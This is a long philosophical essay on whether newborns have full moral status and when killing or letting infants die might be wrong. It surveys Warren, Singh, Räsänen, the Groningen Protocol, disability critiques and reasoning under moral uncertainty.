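### Whether the view is secular

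Lee and George wrote their essay for a council that advised the American president on bioethics, and their argument doesn't appeal to God or scripture. In an endnote, however, they say that human beings have a non-material aspect. They argue that the power to use a concept such as "organism" cannot be material, because the concept applies to things at every place and time. This is weak evidence, since the printed word "organism" is material and applies to the same things.

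An essay in Public Discourse, an American journal, argues that people can accept that we are both animals and persons without mentioning a soul in Aristotle's sense, but cannot make sense of it without one. It also argues that if physical laws alone fixed our thoughts, logic would play no part in what we conclude. But a calculator runs on physical laws alone and still gets its sums right, because engineers arranged its parts to follow arithmetic.

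The moral part of Lee and George's case does not need an immaterial soul. An atheist can agree that human beings think in concepts and make choices, that newborns are already growing towards doing so, and that this gives them full moral status. But without an immaterial soul, a rational nature has to be something in the baby's body, presumably its inborn programme for growing a brain that can reason. This makes their view much like Liao's. It still protects every healthy newborn, including the orphan whose organs could save three children. It also protects Infant A, but probably not Infant B, and it no longer gives a clear reason to think the boundaries between natures are sharp.

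McMahan thinks that defenders of humans' special status tend to end up relying on a hidden property, such as a soul, that science cannot detect. He challenges them to name a detectable property relevant to moral status that an anencephalic baby has to a higher degree than an adult chimpanzee. Liao can name the genes, which are detectable, but he declines to argue independently that they matter, and he suspects that nobody can defend any account of rights without arguing in a circle. Grau can reply that being human is not hidden, but he too has to ask us to accept that it matters.

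So an atheist can hold the kind-membership view, most securely about babies who are developing normally. To give the same status to a baby like Infant B, she has to count being human as a basic reason, as Grau does, or base that status on the people the baby was born to.

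## Relationships, social membership and the effects on other people

A baby who will never be able to reason may still have parents, grandparents and nurses who love her. Those ties could make killing her wrong in two ways. They might raise her moral status, so that killing her wrongs her more than killing a dog wrongs the dog. Or they might leave her status unchanged, and killing her might be wrong because it devastates her family and weakens a rule that protects everyone. These harms to other people are reasons to protect the baby, but they don't show that we owe her anything.

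### Birth as entry into a social world

In *The Moral Significance of Birth* (1989), the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued that people can consistently accept some late abortions and condemn infanticide, although a fetus hardly changes in being born. She thought this looked impossible only because philosophers assumed that a being's relations to others can never help to give it basic rights, and that a single property separates beings with rights from those without. Warren rejected both assumptions. She agreed that sentience and self-awareness matter, and even that killing a newborn is not quite as bad as killing an older human being. But she thought birth matters too, because it ends one relationship and begins others.

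Before birth, nobody can do anything to the fetus except through the woman's body. Warren concluded that the law cannot give full rights to both the woman and the fetus. She had in mind Angie Carder, a woman with cancer who died in 1987, two days after a court ordered a caesarean that she, her family and her doctors all opposed. Carder's baby also died. After birth, other people can feed a baby and get to know it as an individual, and the law can protect it without overriding its mother.

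Warren's argument is a good reason to treat late abortion and infanticide differently, but it does less to establish what the baby itself is owed. She allowed that a newborn may have no property that gives it a stronger right to life than it had just before birth, but wrote that its arrival among other people makes it appropriate to treat it "as if it had such a stronger right".

Malik regards a fetus as part of the woman's body and thinks its status depends partly on whether she wants it. In his view, a physical attachment becomes mainly a social one at birth, and from then on the baby's status comes from belonging to the human community, whatever its mother wants. He thinks the idea of humanity would be meaningless if we did not apply it to newborns or to people with severe disabilities.

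Malik's account would protect unwanted newborns as firmly as wanted ones, but he doesn't explain how a baby becomes a member of the community. If the community has to admit the baby, it could also refuse. If every human being belongs automatically, then being human matters more than any relationship, and a fetus about to be born seems to belong as well.

### Communities that wait

Some communities have refused to accept certain newborns as members. Warren points out that most cultures that tolerated infanticide required a decision within a few days of birth, and often marked the baby's acceptance by washing, feeding or naming it. Romans named a girl on the eighth day and a boy on the ninth. Warren quotes the anthropologist Margaret Mead on the Arapesh of Papua New Guinea, among whom the father waited within earshot of the birth. When the midwives called out the baby's sex, he answered "Wash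 it" or "Do not wash it". In a few cases, when a family already had several girls, the midwives left a new daughter unwashed in the bark basin where she was born.

If a baby's moral status comes from membership in a community, and the community decides who is a member, then the girl in the basin had no such status for her father to violate, because the Arapesh had not accepted her. A slave-owning society could use the same argument to excuse slavery. Anyone who thinks the father wronged his daughter needs a reason that does not depend on her acceptance.

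Warren has a convincing explanation of why people decided so quickly. A baby of two weeks is hardly more self-aware than a newborn, but by then more people love it, so its death is a greater tragedy for them. Tooley thought babies begin to acquire a right to life at about three months, and his theory gives no reason to hurry. But Warren's explanation is about the adults' feelings, and it would also justify deciding just as quickly about a puppy.

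A narrower account relies on parents instead of the community. In *Fetuses, Newborns, and Parental Responsibility*, the philosopher Prabhpal Singh argues that parental responsibilities apply to newborns but not to fetuses, because a pregnant woman with no other children is not yet a parent. People who kill their own newborn violate those responsibilities. Singh considers custom arbitrary, so he bases the responsibilities on the role of parent, which people take on by accepting a pregnancy or adopting.

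*Parental Responsibilities and Moral Status* replies that a woman's relationship with her child begins during pregnancy, when many women already feel attached to the fetus. On Singh's view, a woman who miscarries late in pregnancy was never a parent. A worse difficulty is that some babies have no parents. Singh answers that orphans are conscious and can feel, which also counts against killing them. But a fetus shortly before birth is also conscious and can feel, and Singh turned to relationships to find a difference between such a fetus and a newborn.

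Christopher Bobier raised the same objection in *Orphans and the relational significance of birth* (2021). In *Orphans Cannot Be After-Birth Aborted*, Singh replied that Giubilini and Minerva defended killing a newborn for the reasons that would justify an abortion, mainly the burdens on its parents. An orphan has no parents to burden, so the argument does not apply. Singh is right, but surgeons who wanted the organs of McMahan's orphaned newborn would have a different reason for killing her. On Singh's account, her only protection comes from being conscious and able to feel, and a pig has that protection too.

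An account could avoid these problems by appealing to the relationships a baby is able to have, whether or not anyone offers them. In *The moral significance of being born*, Levy suggests that what may matter is whether a newborn is available, in principle, for interactions in which a carer supports the baby's part. A baby who is ignored is still available in this sense.

### Being raised as a future person

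The philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum have worked out the most detailed theory of this kind. Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, set it out before criticising it. In outline, the argument is:

1. Ordinary adults have a high moral status because of their sophisticated mental capacities.
2. Someone who raises a baby can reasonably aim to turn it into a person with those capacities.
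3. Within such a relationship, the baby's simple activities become early, incomplete versions of what persons do.
4. The capacity to take part in activities of this sort has the same type of value as an adult's capacities.
5. A baby has this capacity, and a dog does not, because nobody can reasonably aim to turn a dog into a person.
6. So a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar abilities.

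When a father answers his daughter's babbling as if she had told him something, her babbling is part of learning to talk, whereas a dog that whines at the door is not learning to talk, however often its owner replies. Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* that almost all of an infant's experience and learning takes place in relationships with people who care for it.

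Since the baby needs only the capacity for such a relationship, she has the higher status even if her parents abandon her. But this capacity depends on what she could become. It is reasonable to raise a baby, but not a dog, as a future person because only the baby has the potential to become one. Anyone who thinks that potential has little moral weight will ask why an adult's plans for it should give it more. The fourth step is also open to doubt, since a beginner's scales are a stage on the way to playing a concerto but don't have the value of a concerto.

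Parents of a severely disabled child may have no reasonable hope of raising a self-aware, reasoning adult. Jaworska and Tannenbaum say that these parents can still use that goal as a standard for choosing the next best thing. A mother might read to a son who will never speak, for example, because language is part of a good human life. This assumes that becoming a person would be good for him in a way that it would not be for a dog. Jaworska and Tannenbaum consider judging what is good for a being either by what is normal for its species or by the potential in its own genes.

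Timmerman and Fischer think that basing moral status on either the norm for a species or an individual's genes leads to absurd results. They imagine a girl called Anomaly, who has human parents but also a mutation that makes her the first of a new species. She looks human, but her mind will never develop beyond an average two-year-old's. If the norm for a species sets the standard, she has a lower status than a disabled human child with the same mental life. If genes set it, two equally disabled babies can differ in status because one has a genetic defect and the other's brain went wrong later. They also imagine a puppy, Briefly, whose genes a scientist alters so that he could become a person, then changes back an hour later. They doubt that having had this potential for an hour makes any difference to how we should treat Briefly now, and ask why having had it should make a difference in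 the disabled baby's case.

Jaworska and Tannenbaum could say that Anomaly's parents may raise her as a person anyway, because they are her parents. Timmerman and Fischer reply that if an outside reason like that is enough, then promising a dying and deluded relative to bring up the dog as a person could raise the dog's status. None of these cases undermines the claim about healthy newborns, whose parents can reasonably expect them to grow into reasoning adults.

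### Fellowship in African ethics

Many African philosophers give community a larger place in morality than most European and American philosophers do. Lougheed (2025) compares two secular theories from this tradition in *Classic Pro-Choice Thought Experiments and African Communitarianism*. Writers in the tradition often use "person" to mean someone who has achieved moral maturity, so a newborn can matter a great deal without being a person in their sense.

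Motsamai Molefe holds that the aim of morality is to develop one's character, and above all one's sympathy, which people can do only in a community. In his view, the capacity for sympathy gives human beings their dignity, and the potential for it gives a fetus a partial moral status, which he thinks is enough to forbid abortion except to save the mother's life. A healthy newborn has the same potential and so must have at least as much protection, though because of that potential and not because it belongs to a family or a village.

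Thaddeus Metz thinks that human beings matter because they can love and be loved, or more exactly, because they can share a sense of "we" with others and help them for their own sake. On his account, beings have moral status if they could in principle relate to others in this way, whether or not they do. Some beings can both befriend others and be befriended. Many animals can only be befriended, and Metz gives them partial status. He also holds that a human being's status grows as it develops from embryo to infant.

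On Metz's account, a newborn whom nobody has held counts for as much as one with a doting family. It is less clear that she counts for more than a dog, since a dog can greet its owner, miss him and defend him, while a newborn can do little more than receive affection. Metz could reply that people can draw a baby into their common life more fully than they can a dog. But if that is because of what the baby will become, he is appealing to potential, and if it is because adults find babies easier to love, her status depends on how adults happen to feel.

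### What other people lose

The claim that infanticide harms others is easier to defend, because it needs no theory of the baby's status. In *Why Pro-Life Arguments Still Are Not Convincing*, the philosopher Joona Räsänen quotes Lindsey Porter's argument that a tree lobster, a large and very rare insect, has no right to life, but that we must not kill one because we care about biodiversity and so few are left. Porter's doctoral thesis rejects the two most plausible relational versions of the idea that birth changes a baby's status. But killing babies, like killing tree lobsters, might still be wrong for reasons other than their own moral status.

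Warren gives several reasons against infanticide that rest on other people's interests. Most people care deeply about infants, and not only their own. In rich countries, people who want to adopt will usually take a baby whose parents can't raise it, so killing the baby deprives these would-be parents of a child. Because adoption is available, a ban on infanticide places few unbearable burdens on the birth parents.

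Giubilini and Minerva claim that adoption can be harder on a mother than her baby's death, citing evidence that mothers who give up a child often dream of its return. But that evidence compares these mothers with people grieving a death, not with mothers who chose to have a healthy baby killed, some of whom would presumably suffer a good deal. Warren accepts that a mother may be devastated at the thought of never seeing her child again. She recommends adoptions that let mother and child keep in touch, and enough help for poor parents that they don't have to give up a child.

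Secular participants disputed the same point in online discussions in 2012 and 2014. One wanted the law to let parents kill their own child, for any reason except sadism, until ten months after birth. Another asked what parents could gain from this that adoption would not give them. The reply was that the state should not ban an act just because nobody can think of a good reason for it. That principle is sensible for harmless acts, but applying it here assumes that the killing has no victim. Somebody else observed that severely disabled children often wait for adoption and are never adopted, and that the money a state spends on their care would save more lives if it were spent on mosquito nets. An opponent answered that a government could find savings in many better places, such as nuclear submarines.

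Some people also fear that a society that tolerates infanticide will become callous in other ways. Warren doubts it, since Mead describes the Arapesh, who tolerated infanticide, as gentle people who treated their children with great kindness. One society proves little, but the example counts against the claim that such callousness is inevitable.

If infanticide is wrong because it harms other people, it can be permissible where it does no such harm or where the alternatives are worse. Warren accepts this, and gives the example of a nomadic woman who has a second baby too soon after the first and can neither nurse nor carry both. If the woman has no access to contraception or abortion and nobody else can take the baby, Warren thinks that killing it may be the least tragic choice. Replying to a reader who made a similar point, Malik agreed that people once had understandable reasons for infanticide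 and now have good reasons not to practise it.

### Why draw the line at birth

Even someone who thinks that moral status grows gradually may want the law to protect every baby equally from a fixed moment. In the online discussions, one participant defended birth as a Schelling fence, a boundary that people can hold to because it stands out, even if the cases on either side are much alike. (The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without agreeing on anything.) The argument was that opponents of abortion can defend conception and its supporters can defend birth, but nobody has proposed a good boundary after birth. A German participant objected that birth is not the obvious fence for abortion in Europe, where many countries forbid most abortions much earlier. That is true, but an earlier limit on abortion doesn't support a later limit for infanticide.

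Attempts to set a limit later than birth support the argument for drawing the line at birth. Singer gave up the 28-day period he and Kuhse had proposed, and Giubilini and Minerva, as Malik notes, suggested no limit for healthy newborns because it would depend on their neurological development. Warren adds a political reason, which is that powerful groups have long claimed that the people they oppress are mentally inferior, so a test of mental ability for people already born would invite abuse.

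Artificial wombs may soon make it unclear whether a baby has been born. *Considering the Developing Entity in an Artificial Womb as a Patient* (Drouin, Cavolo and colleagues, 2025) describes fluid-filled bags meant for babies at 22 to 25 weeks' gestation, which supply oxygen and food through the umbilical cord. One team in Philadelphia has used them successfully with more than 300 sheep fetuses. Some philosophers say that a human fetus moved into such a bag would not have been fully born, because its heart and lungs would still work as a fetus's do. Others cite the World Health Organization's definition, which counts a baby as born if it has completely left its mother and shows signs of life, such as a heartbeat. By that definition, a six-week embryo in an artificial womb would also have been born.

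Drouin and colleagues would avoid the question by treating the fetus in the bag as a patient, to whom doctors have duties whether or not it is a person. Warren's reasons support a similar answer for a 22-week fetus in the bag, because it no longer occupies anyone's body and other people can take over its care, which are the two facts that make birth important to her.

### Whether parents may refuse to let a child live

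The case for protecting unwanted babies relies heavily on adoption, but Räsänen has argued that adoption does not give parents everything they are entitled to. In *Ectogenesis, Abortion and a Right to the Death of the Fetus*, he claims that even if doctors could remove a fetus alive and grow it in an artificial womb, its genetic parents may insist on its death instead. If it lived, other people might still treat them as its parents, and they might feel responsible for it. A child with their genes would exist without their consent, which he thinks violates their genetic privacy. He also regards an early fetus as the parents' joint property, because it takes both of them to supply all its genes. Both must therefore agree to its death.

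Räsänen does not think children are property, but in his later article he suggests that genetic privacy might entitle parents to kill a newborn, or leave it to die, even if it has a right to life. He does not say the argument succeeds, but offers it to show that granting infants a right to life does not settle whether infanticide is wrong.

The philosophers Eric Mathison and Jeremy Davis point out that sperm donors, surrogate mothers and parents who give up a child can all feel unwanted obligations, but hardly anyone thinks they may therefore have the child killed. Räsänen replies that many philosophers believe sperm donors have parental duties. He also cites Porter's view that birth parents remain obliged to their child for life, even after an adoption. If Porter is right, nobody else can take the obligation away.

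This does not help his case, because a duty to a child is a duty to look after the child's interests. A debtor cannot honourably clear a debt by murdering the lender. Singh's comparison with promises is more plausible. A parent who cannot bring up a child can pass the responsibility to someone who will, and may have a duty to do so. If some obligation remains, such as answering the child's questions about family illnesses, it is a small burden compared with a life.

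*Why a right to life rules out infanticide*, a reply to Räsänen, rejects the appeal to privacy. It argues that the right to life outranks a right to privacy because we need to be alive to enjoy any other right. It lists the accepted reasons for overriding an adult's right to life (self-defence, just war, capital punishment and voluntary euthanasia) and finds that none of them applies to an infant. The list leaves out Thomson's violinist, who has a right to life but may still be unplugged from the person whose kidneys keep him alive. But a newborn whom other people can feed does not need the use of anyone's body in this way.

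Räsänen has to explain why parents may not kill a ten-year-old, who also carries their genes. He borrows McMahan's idea and answers that an older child has a strong time-relative interest in living. This undermines his argument, because if the parents' privacy prevails only when the child's interest is weaker, then the newborn never had the same right to life as the ten-year-old.

### Babies nobody would miss

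Suppose a couple who live alone in a remote place tell nobody about a pregnancy and painlessly kill their healthy daughter on the day she is born. They feel no regret, no relative grieves, no one who hoped to adopt her knows she existed, and nobody's trust in anything suffers. If infanticide were wrong only because of its effects on other people, the couple would have done almost nothing wrong. Yet the fact that nobody cared about her seems, if anything, to make the killing worse.

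Critics have long objected that Warren's defence of abortion would permit infanticide as well, as Card (2000) notes in *Infanticide and the Liberal View on Abortion*. Warren had tried to answer this objection in a postscript to an earlier essay, where she said that newborns, like dolphins and chimpanzees, are enough like persons that killing them needs a very strong justification. Secular Pro-Life, in *A Critique of Mary Anne Warren's On the Moral and Legal Status*, says this side-steps the issue, because she had denied that a potential person has the rights of an actual one.

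One answer is that effects on others justify a general rule that covers every baby. Drivers must stop at a red light even when the road is empty, because letting each driver judge when to stop would not keep anyone safe. Similarly, a law that protected only babies whom somebody loved would make every baby's safety depend on an inquiry into other people's feelings. This is a good reason for the law to punish the couple, but it doesn't explain why they seem to have wronged their daughter, since a driver who goes through a red light on an empty road wrongs nobody.

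Warren's rejection of a single criterion allows a better answer, because effects on other people need not be the only reason against killing a baby. However little the couple cared about their daughter, they wronged her because she could feel and had a life ahead of her that she would have enjoyed. In ordinary cases, the grief of relatives and the hopes of adopters are further reasons, and together they all make a very strong case against killing any healthy newborn in a country where others would take it in.

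But if relationships count, everyone's relationships count. The orphan in McMahan's example has no family, while the three five-year-olds who need her organs have parents who would be heartbroken to lose them. Counting these ties strengthens the case for killing her. A rule that surgeons must never kill one patient to save others would protect her, and other people's interests support that rule, since few parents would take a baby to a hospital that broke it. Those interests would support the rule much less if the surgeons could be sure that nobody would find out.

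## How the accounts judge particular newborns

Nearly every account gives some reason not to kill a healthy baby whose parents love her, even if that reason is only her parents' loss. The accounts differ much more about babies who are unwanted, disabled, dying or in pain, and these are also the babies parents and doctors have to make decisions about.

### Six babies

Imagine six newborns. Two are healthy, but only one of them has parents who want her. The third has Down's syndrome and a repairable heart defect. The fourth was born at 23 weeks and might survive in intensive care. The fifth has anencephaly, so she has a brainstem but no cerebral hemispheres and will never be conscious. The sixth has an incurable disease that causes severe pain no drug can relieve.

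For the first five newborns, the table shows how strong an objection each account, taken alone, provides to killing the baby painlessly for other people's benefit. The final column shows whether the account would permit a doctor to kill the suffering baby for the baby's own sake.

| Account | Healthy, wanted | Healthy, unwanted | Down's syndrome | 23 weeks | Anencephaly | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
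| Rational soul from conception | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | forbids |
| Interest in avoiding pain | none | none | none | none | none | allows |
| Self-awareness | none | none | none | none | none | allows |
| Time-relative interest | moderate | moderate | moderate | weak or none | none | allows |
| Valuable future | strong | strong | strong | strong if the baby could survive | none | allows |
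| Potential to reason | strong | strong | strong | strong | none | leaves open |
| Rational kind | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong, but disputed | usually forbids |
| Relationships | strong | depends on others | depends on others | depends on others | depends on others | leaves open |

Marquis and Warren would both protect the wanted baby, but they differ on the unwanted one. Marquis would protect the unwanted baby just as firmly, because his future is as good as the wanted baby's. Warren's reasons for protecting him are strong if somebody would adopt him and weaker if nobody would.

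Every account that strongly protects healthy babies for their own sake also protects babies with Down's syndrome. Most people with the condition learn to talk, make friends and form plans, and in rich countries they now live to about 60 on average.

Marquis would protect a baby born at 23 weeks if it could survive. McMahan's view implies that there may not yet be anyone there to lose a future, though there would be a few weeks later. No doctor could identify the day this changed.

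People who usually agree in defending infants disagree about anencephalic babies. Marquis's account and the appeal to potential do not protect them. Lee and George would protect them, though critics doubt that these babies have a rational nature. People who believe in souls also disagree, since those who think the soul is whatever is conscious have no reason to believe that an anencephalic baby has one.

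### Killing for the baby's sake

The argument for killing a baby to end its pain has to be that the rest of its life would contain so much suffering, and so little else, that death would be better for it. Death would be bad for an unwanted baby killed to spare its parents, so the argument in that case has to be that the baby's loss matters less than the parents' relief.

Full moral status does not settle whether mercy killing is wrong. Most people who base moral status on having a soul or belonging to a rational kind forbid it, because they think nobody may intentionally kill an innocent human being, even one who would be better off dead. But people who accept euthanasia for dying adults do not think those adults matter less. For them, the difficulty is that a baby cannot ask to die. They might conclude that nobody may make that choice for someone else, or that parents may make it for their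 baby, since they already make other grave choices, such as switching off a ventilator.

The view that newborns have a lower moral status makes mercy killing easier to defend, but it also weakens the case against killing a baby for its organs or to relieve its parents. This is why people so often confuse the Groningen doctors with Giubilini and Minerva. The doctors defended killing a baby only for its own sake, and anyone can agree with them and still condemn the killing of a healthy newborn.

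### Letting babies die

Doctors let far more babies die than they kill. Verhagen and Sauer (2005) reported in *The Groningen Protocol* that about 1,000 children a year died in the Netherlands before their first birthday, about 600 of them after a medical decision about the end of life. When a baby has no chance of survival, hardly anyone objects to stopping treatment.

Parents and doctors have also let babies die who would have had good lives. In 1982 a boy with Down's syndrome was born in Bloomington, Indiana, with a gullet that did not reach his stomach. His parents refused the operation that would have let him eat, the state's courts did not intervene, and he died after six days. Surgeons would have operated on a baby with the same blockage and no Down's syndrome, so his welfare cannot explain the decision. In response, Congress passed a law in 1984 that treats such refusals as medical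 neglect, with exceptions for babies who are permanently comatose or whose treatment would only prolong their dying.

The rules for extremely premature babies are less settled. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2024), in *Should Parents be able to Request Non-Resuscitation*, take opposite sides on a baby due to be born at 25 weeks in Singapore, whose parents fear disability and want doctors to let him die. Of a hundred such babies in intensive care, about 80 would survive. About 40 of the survivors would have at most a mild lasting impairment, and about 16 would have a major one. British, Australian and Canadian doctors normally treat babies born after 24 weeks. The Dutch seem to let parents decide until 26 weeks. In 40 Chinese units, doctors withheld treatment from 15% of babies born at 25 weeks, for economic or social reasons.

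Savulescu would respect the parents' wishes. He argues that nobody has defined the point at which a life stops being worth living, and that the parents will carry much of the burden. He adds that if a woman may abort a fetus at 25 weeks because of an abnormality, parents should be able to refuse treatment for a newborn of the same age with the same abnormality. Wilkinson replies that parents may not refuse a blood transfusion or effective chemotherapy for a child, and that the great majority of people born this early have lives they value.

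Wilkinson has the stronger argument about the baby's interests. Even if it is hard to say exactly when a life is not worth living, a baby with these chances is far from that point. The comparison with abortion is harder to answer. It repeats McMahan's point about viable fetuses and premature babies, and it is a problem for anyone who accepts the abortion but rejects the parents' request.

### Organs from anencephalic babies

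In 1992 the parents of Theresa Ann Campo Pearson, an anencephalic baby born in Florida, asked the courts to let surgeons take her organs for other children before she died. The judges refused. She died within ten days, and by then her organs could no longer be transplanted. McMahan explains that the organs usually become unusable when doctors wait for an anencephalic baby to die naturally.

West German courts in the 1980s held that anencephalic babies are never alive, and that surgeons who took their organs therefore killed nobody. McMahan points out that doctors can tell when these babies die, which they could not do if the babies had never been alive.

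In 1995 the American Medical Association declared that surgeons could ethically remove the organs of a living anencephalic baby to save other children. It reversed this position within months, which McMahan attributes to pressure from religious organisations. The association's ethics council said instead that doctors did not know enough about whether such babies have any consciousness. If they can feel, the case changes on almost every account in the table.

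McMahan concludes that the taboo does not cover at least one kind of infanticide, although the people who defended it did not call it infanticide. He also notices that most people who would allow it would not let surgeons take vital organs from an adult whose cerebral hemispheres had been destroyed, even if the adult had agreed in advance. Neither patient can become conscious, and only the adult consented, so it is hard to see why the baby should have less protection. Perhaps people feel they owe something to the person the adult used to be.

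The dispute has faded mainly because fewer anencephalic babies are born alive. Doctors now detect the condition during pregnancy, and many women have an abortion.

### The Groningen Protocol

The suffering baby is the one the Dutch rules are about. Eduard Verhagen and Pieter Sauer, paediatricians in Groningen, drew up their protocol in 2002 with a local prosecutor. It concerned babies who did not need intensive care, so that doctors could not let them die by withdrawing it, but who faced severe and lasting suffering. The protocol set five conditions:

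1. The diagnosis and prognosis are certain.
2. The baby's suffering is hopeless and unbearable.
3. At least one independent doctor confirms the diagnosis, the prognosis and the suffering.
4. Both parents give informed consent.
5. The doctor carries out the procedure to accepted medical standards.

Verhagen and Sauer also reviewed 22 deaths that doctors across the Netherlands had reported to prosecutors over seven years. All the babies had very severe spina bifida, a condition in which the spine and spinal cord do not form properly. Prosecutors charged none of the doctors. But a survey of Dutch specialists suggested that there were 15 to 20 such deaths a year, while doctors reported about three. Verhagen and Sauer hoped that clear rules would lead doctors to report the rest.

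In 2016 the Dutch government set up a national review committee, the Beoordelingscommissie LZA/LP&K, and adopted similar conditions. Ending a newborn's life is still a crime, but a doctor can plead necessity, arguing that the duty to relieve suffering left no other reasonable course. If the committee finds that the doctor took due care, prosecutors normally close the case. According to the committee's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, between 2016 and 2025 doctors reported ending one newborn's life, in 2017, and performing 36 late abortions. The three abortions in 2025 were at 30, 32 and 35 weeks, after a virus had badly damaged each fetus's brain.

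One likely reason for the shift is that since 2007 Dutch women have been able to have a detailed scan at about 20 weeks, which finds most cases of severe spina bifida in time for an ordinary abortion. Better pain relief may be another. *Consensus-based guidelines*, which covers epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear at a touch, reports that Dutch doctors ended the lives of at least two babies whose pain they could not control. But it also cites evidence that most parents who discussed euthanasia never asked for it, because palliative care was enough.

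Since February 2024 the committee has also reviewed the deaths of children aged one to twelve. Hart van Nederland's *Arts niet vervolgd na eerste levensbeëindiging bij ernstig zieke peuter* (2026) describes the first case, which came at the end of 2025. The child was born at 26 weeks and suffered extensive brain damage. At almost two he could hardly see, could not speak, was constantly short of breath and had several epileptic seizures a day, which drugs barely reduced. The committee found that the doctor had acted with due care, and in September 2026 prosecutors decided not to bring charges.

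Belgium has no equivalent rule. Its parliament's 2014 change to the law covers only voluntary euthanasia, according to *Dutch government to expand euthanasia law to include children*, so it does not protect a Belgian doctor who ends a newborn's life.

### What disabled critics say

Harriet McBryde Johnson, an American lawyer born with a muscle-wasting disease, debated Singer at Princeton in 2002 and wrote about it in the New York Times Magazine. She said that Singer thought her parents should have had the option of killing her as a baby, though he did not want to kill her now. Her objection did not depend on religion. She denied that disabled people are worse off in any useful sense, because too many other things affect how well a life goes, and because people build good lives within limits that nobody would choose. When Singer asked her to imagine a disabled child watching other children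 play on a beach, she answered that she had been that child and had enjoyed the beach without running.

Singer answers that his view threatens nobody who can want to go on living. He can also point to Parfit's pregnant woman, who would do nothing wrong by refusing a harmless pill that would prevent her child's disability if disability made no difference. The example is a fair reply to the claim that disability never makes a life harder, but it shows only that a child is better off without the disability, not that a disabled baby would be better off dead. If the baby would not be better off dead, the killing would be for somebody else's benefit.

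The Groningen cases raise the same worry more sharply. In all 22, doctors cited severe suffering but also the prediction that the child would never be self-sufficient. In 18 they cited an expected inability to communicate, and in 13 a long life expectancy, which they counted as a reason for ending the life because the suffering would last longer. Many adults with spina bifida depend on others every day and are glad to be alive. *Why the Groningen Protocol Should Be Rejected* calls the justification for these deaths "woefully inadequate", and *The “gray zone” in pediatric end-of-life care* warns that predictions about quality of life may be wrong and that families may feel social or financial pressure.

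Verhagen and Sauer say that experienced nurses and parents can judge a baby's suffering from its crying, its movements and its response to feeding, and that pain scales help. This is reasonable for pain the baby feels now, but much less convincing for pain that doctors expect years later, or for dependence, which is not a form of suffering. Since 2024 there has also been less reason to act on a forecast, because Dutch parents and doctors can wait past the child's first birthday without losing the option of ending its life.

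Critics also question who sits on the committee that reviews these cases. In Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of questions from the Dutch parliament, members of the right-wing party Forum for Democracy noted that the committee consists of a lawyer, four doctors and an ethicist, with nobody to represent disabled people. They also noted that it had never found a doctor careless. A defender could reply that this is because the doctors who report cases are the ones who follow the rules. Even so, adding a disabled member would be a simple way to test forecasts about kinds of life that the other members have not experienced.

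### Acting when the accounts disagree

Parents and doctors have to make decisions before philosophers agree about moral status, and one proposal is to treat moral doubt like any other risk. Braddock (2025), in *If abortion substantially risks homicide, it should be illegal*, imagines a demolition expert who sees something moving in a building just before she is due to blow it up. It is probably a stray animal, but it could be a child. She will lose her job if she stops to check, but clearly she should. Braddock thinks abortion after ten weeks is similar, because he puts the chance that the fetus has full moral status at more than one in five.

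The reasoning is easier to assess with numbers, which are invented here. Let killing an adult count as 100 on a scale of wrongness. A doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that newborns have full moral status, and an 80% chance that killing one painlessly counts as only 10. For him, the expected wrongness of killing a healthy newborn is:

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28

Suppose that giving the baby up for adoption would place a burden of 15 on the parents, on the same scale. The doctor thinks killing the baby is probably permissible, since 10 is less than 15, but he should not do it, because 28 is more than 15.

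On the same figures, taking the organs of McMahan's orphaned newborn looks like a lesser wrong than letting the three five-year-olds die, which counts as 60 if failing to save one child counts as 20. The calculation would favour sparing the orphan only if the doctor thought it more than about 56% likely that newborns have full moral status.

The doctor has no cautious option with the suffering baby, because giving the injection is terrible if mercy killing is wrong, and refusing leaves a baby in agony if it is right. This helps explain why Braddock and Wilkinson draw opposite conclusions from uncertainty. Braddock is unsure whether the victim has full moral status, and that uncertainty makes it safer not to kill. Wilkinson says we should let parents decide about the most premature babies because we are unsure whether treatment would do them more good than harm, so either choice could be the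 harmful one.

A common objection is that this sort of reasoning has unacceptable implications. If there is a 1% chance that a pig has full moral status, killing it counts as at least 1 on the scale, or a hundredth of a murder, and hardly anyone thinks that getting its meat could justify that. The argument could also forbid early abortion and destroying spare embryos from fertility treatment. Worse, anyone who gives the slightest credence to a view on which some act is infinitely wrong would have to obey that view whatever the consequences.

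Braddock's threshold of one in five excludes the remotest possibilities, but it oddly makes a 19% chance count for nothing and a 21% chance decisive. He also treats widespread disagreement as evidence that a fetus may be a person, and people disagree about animals too. Some philosophers accept the conclusion about pigs. Others doubt that the calculations mean anything, since we don't know how to put Marquis's and Singer's ideas of a serious wrong on one scale.

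These objections are strongest where the chance of full moral status is small, or where caution places a heavy burden on someone, as it does on a woman who has to continue a pregnancy. Neither is true of a healthy newborn whose parents do not want him. Many thoughtful people believe he has full moral status, and if someone else would raise him, his parents lose comparatively little by letting him live.
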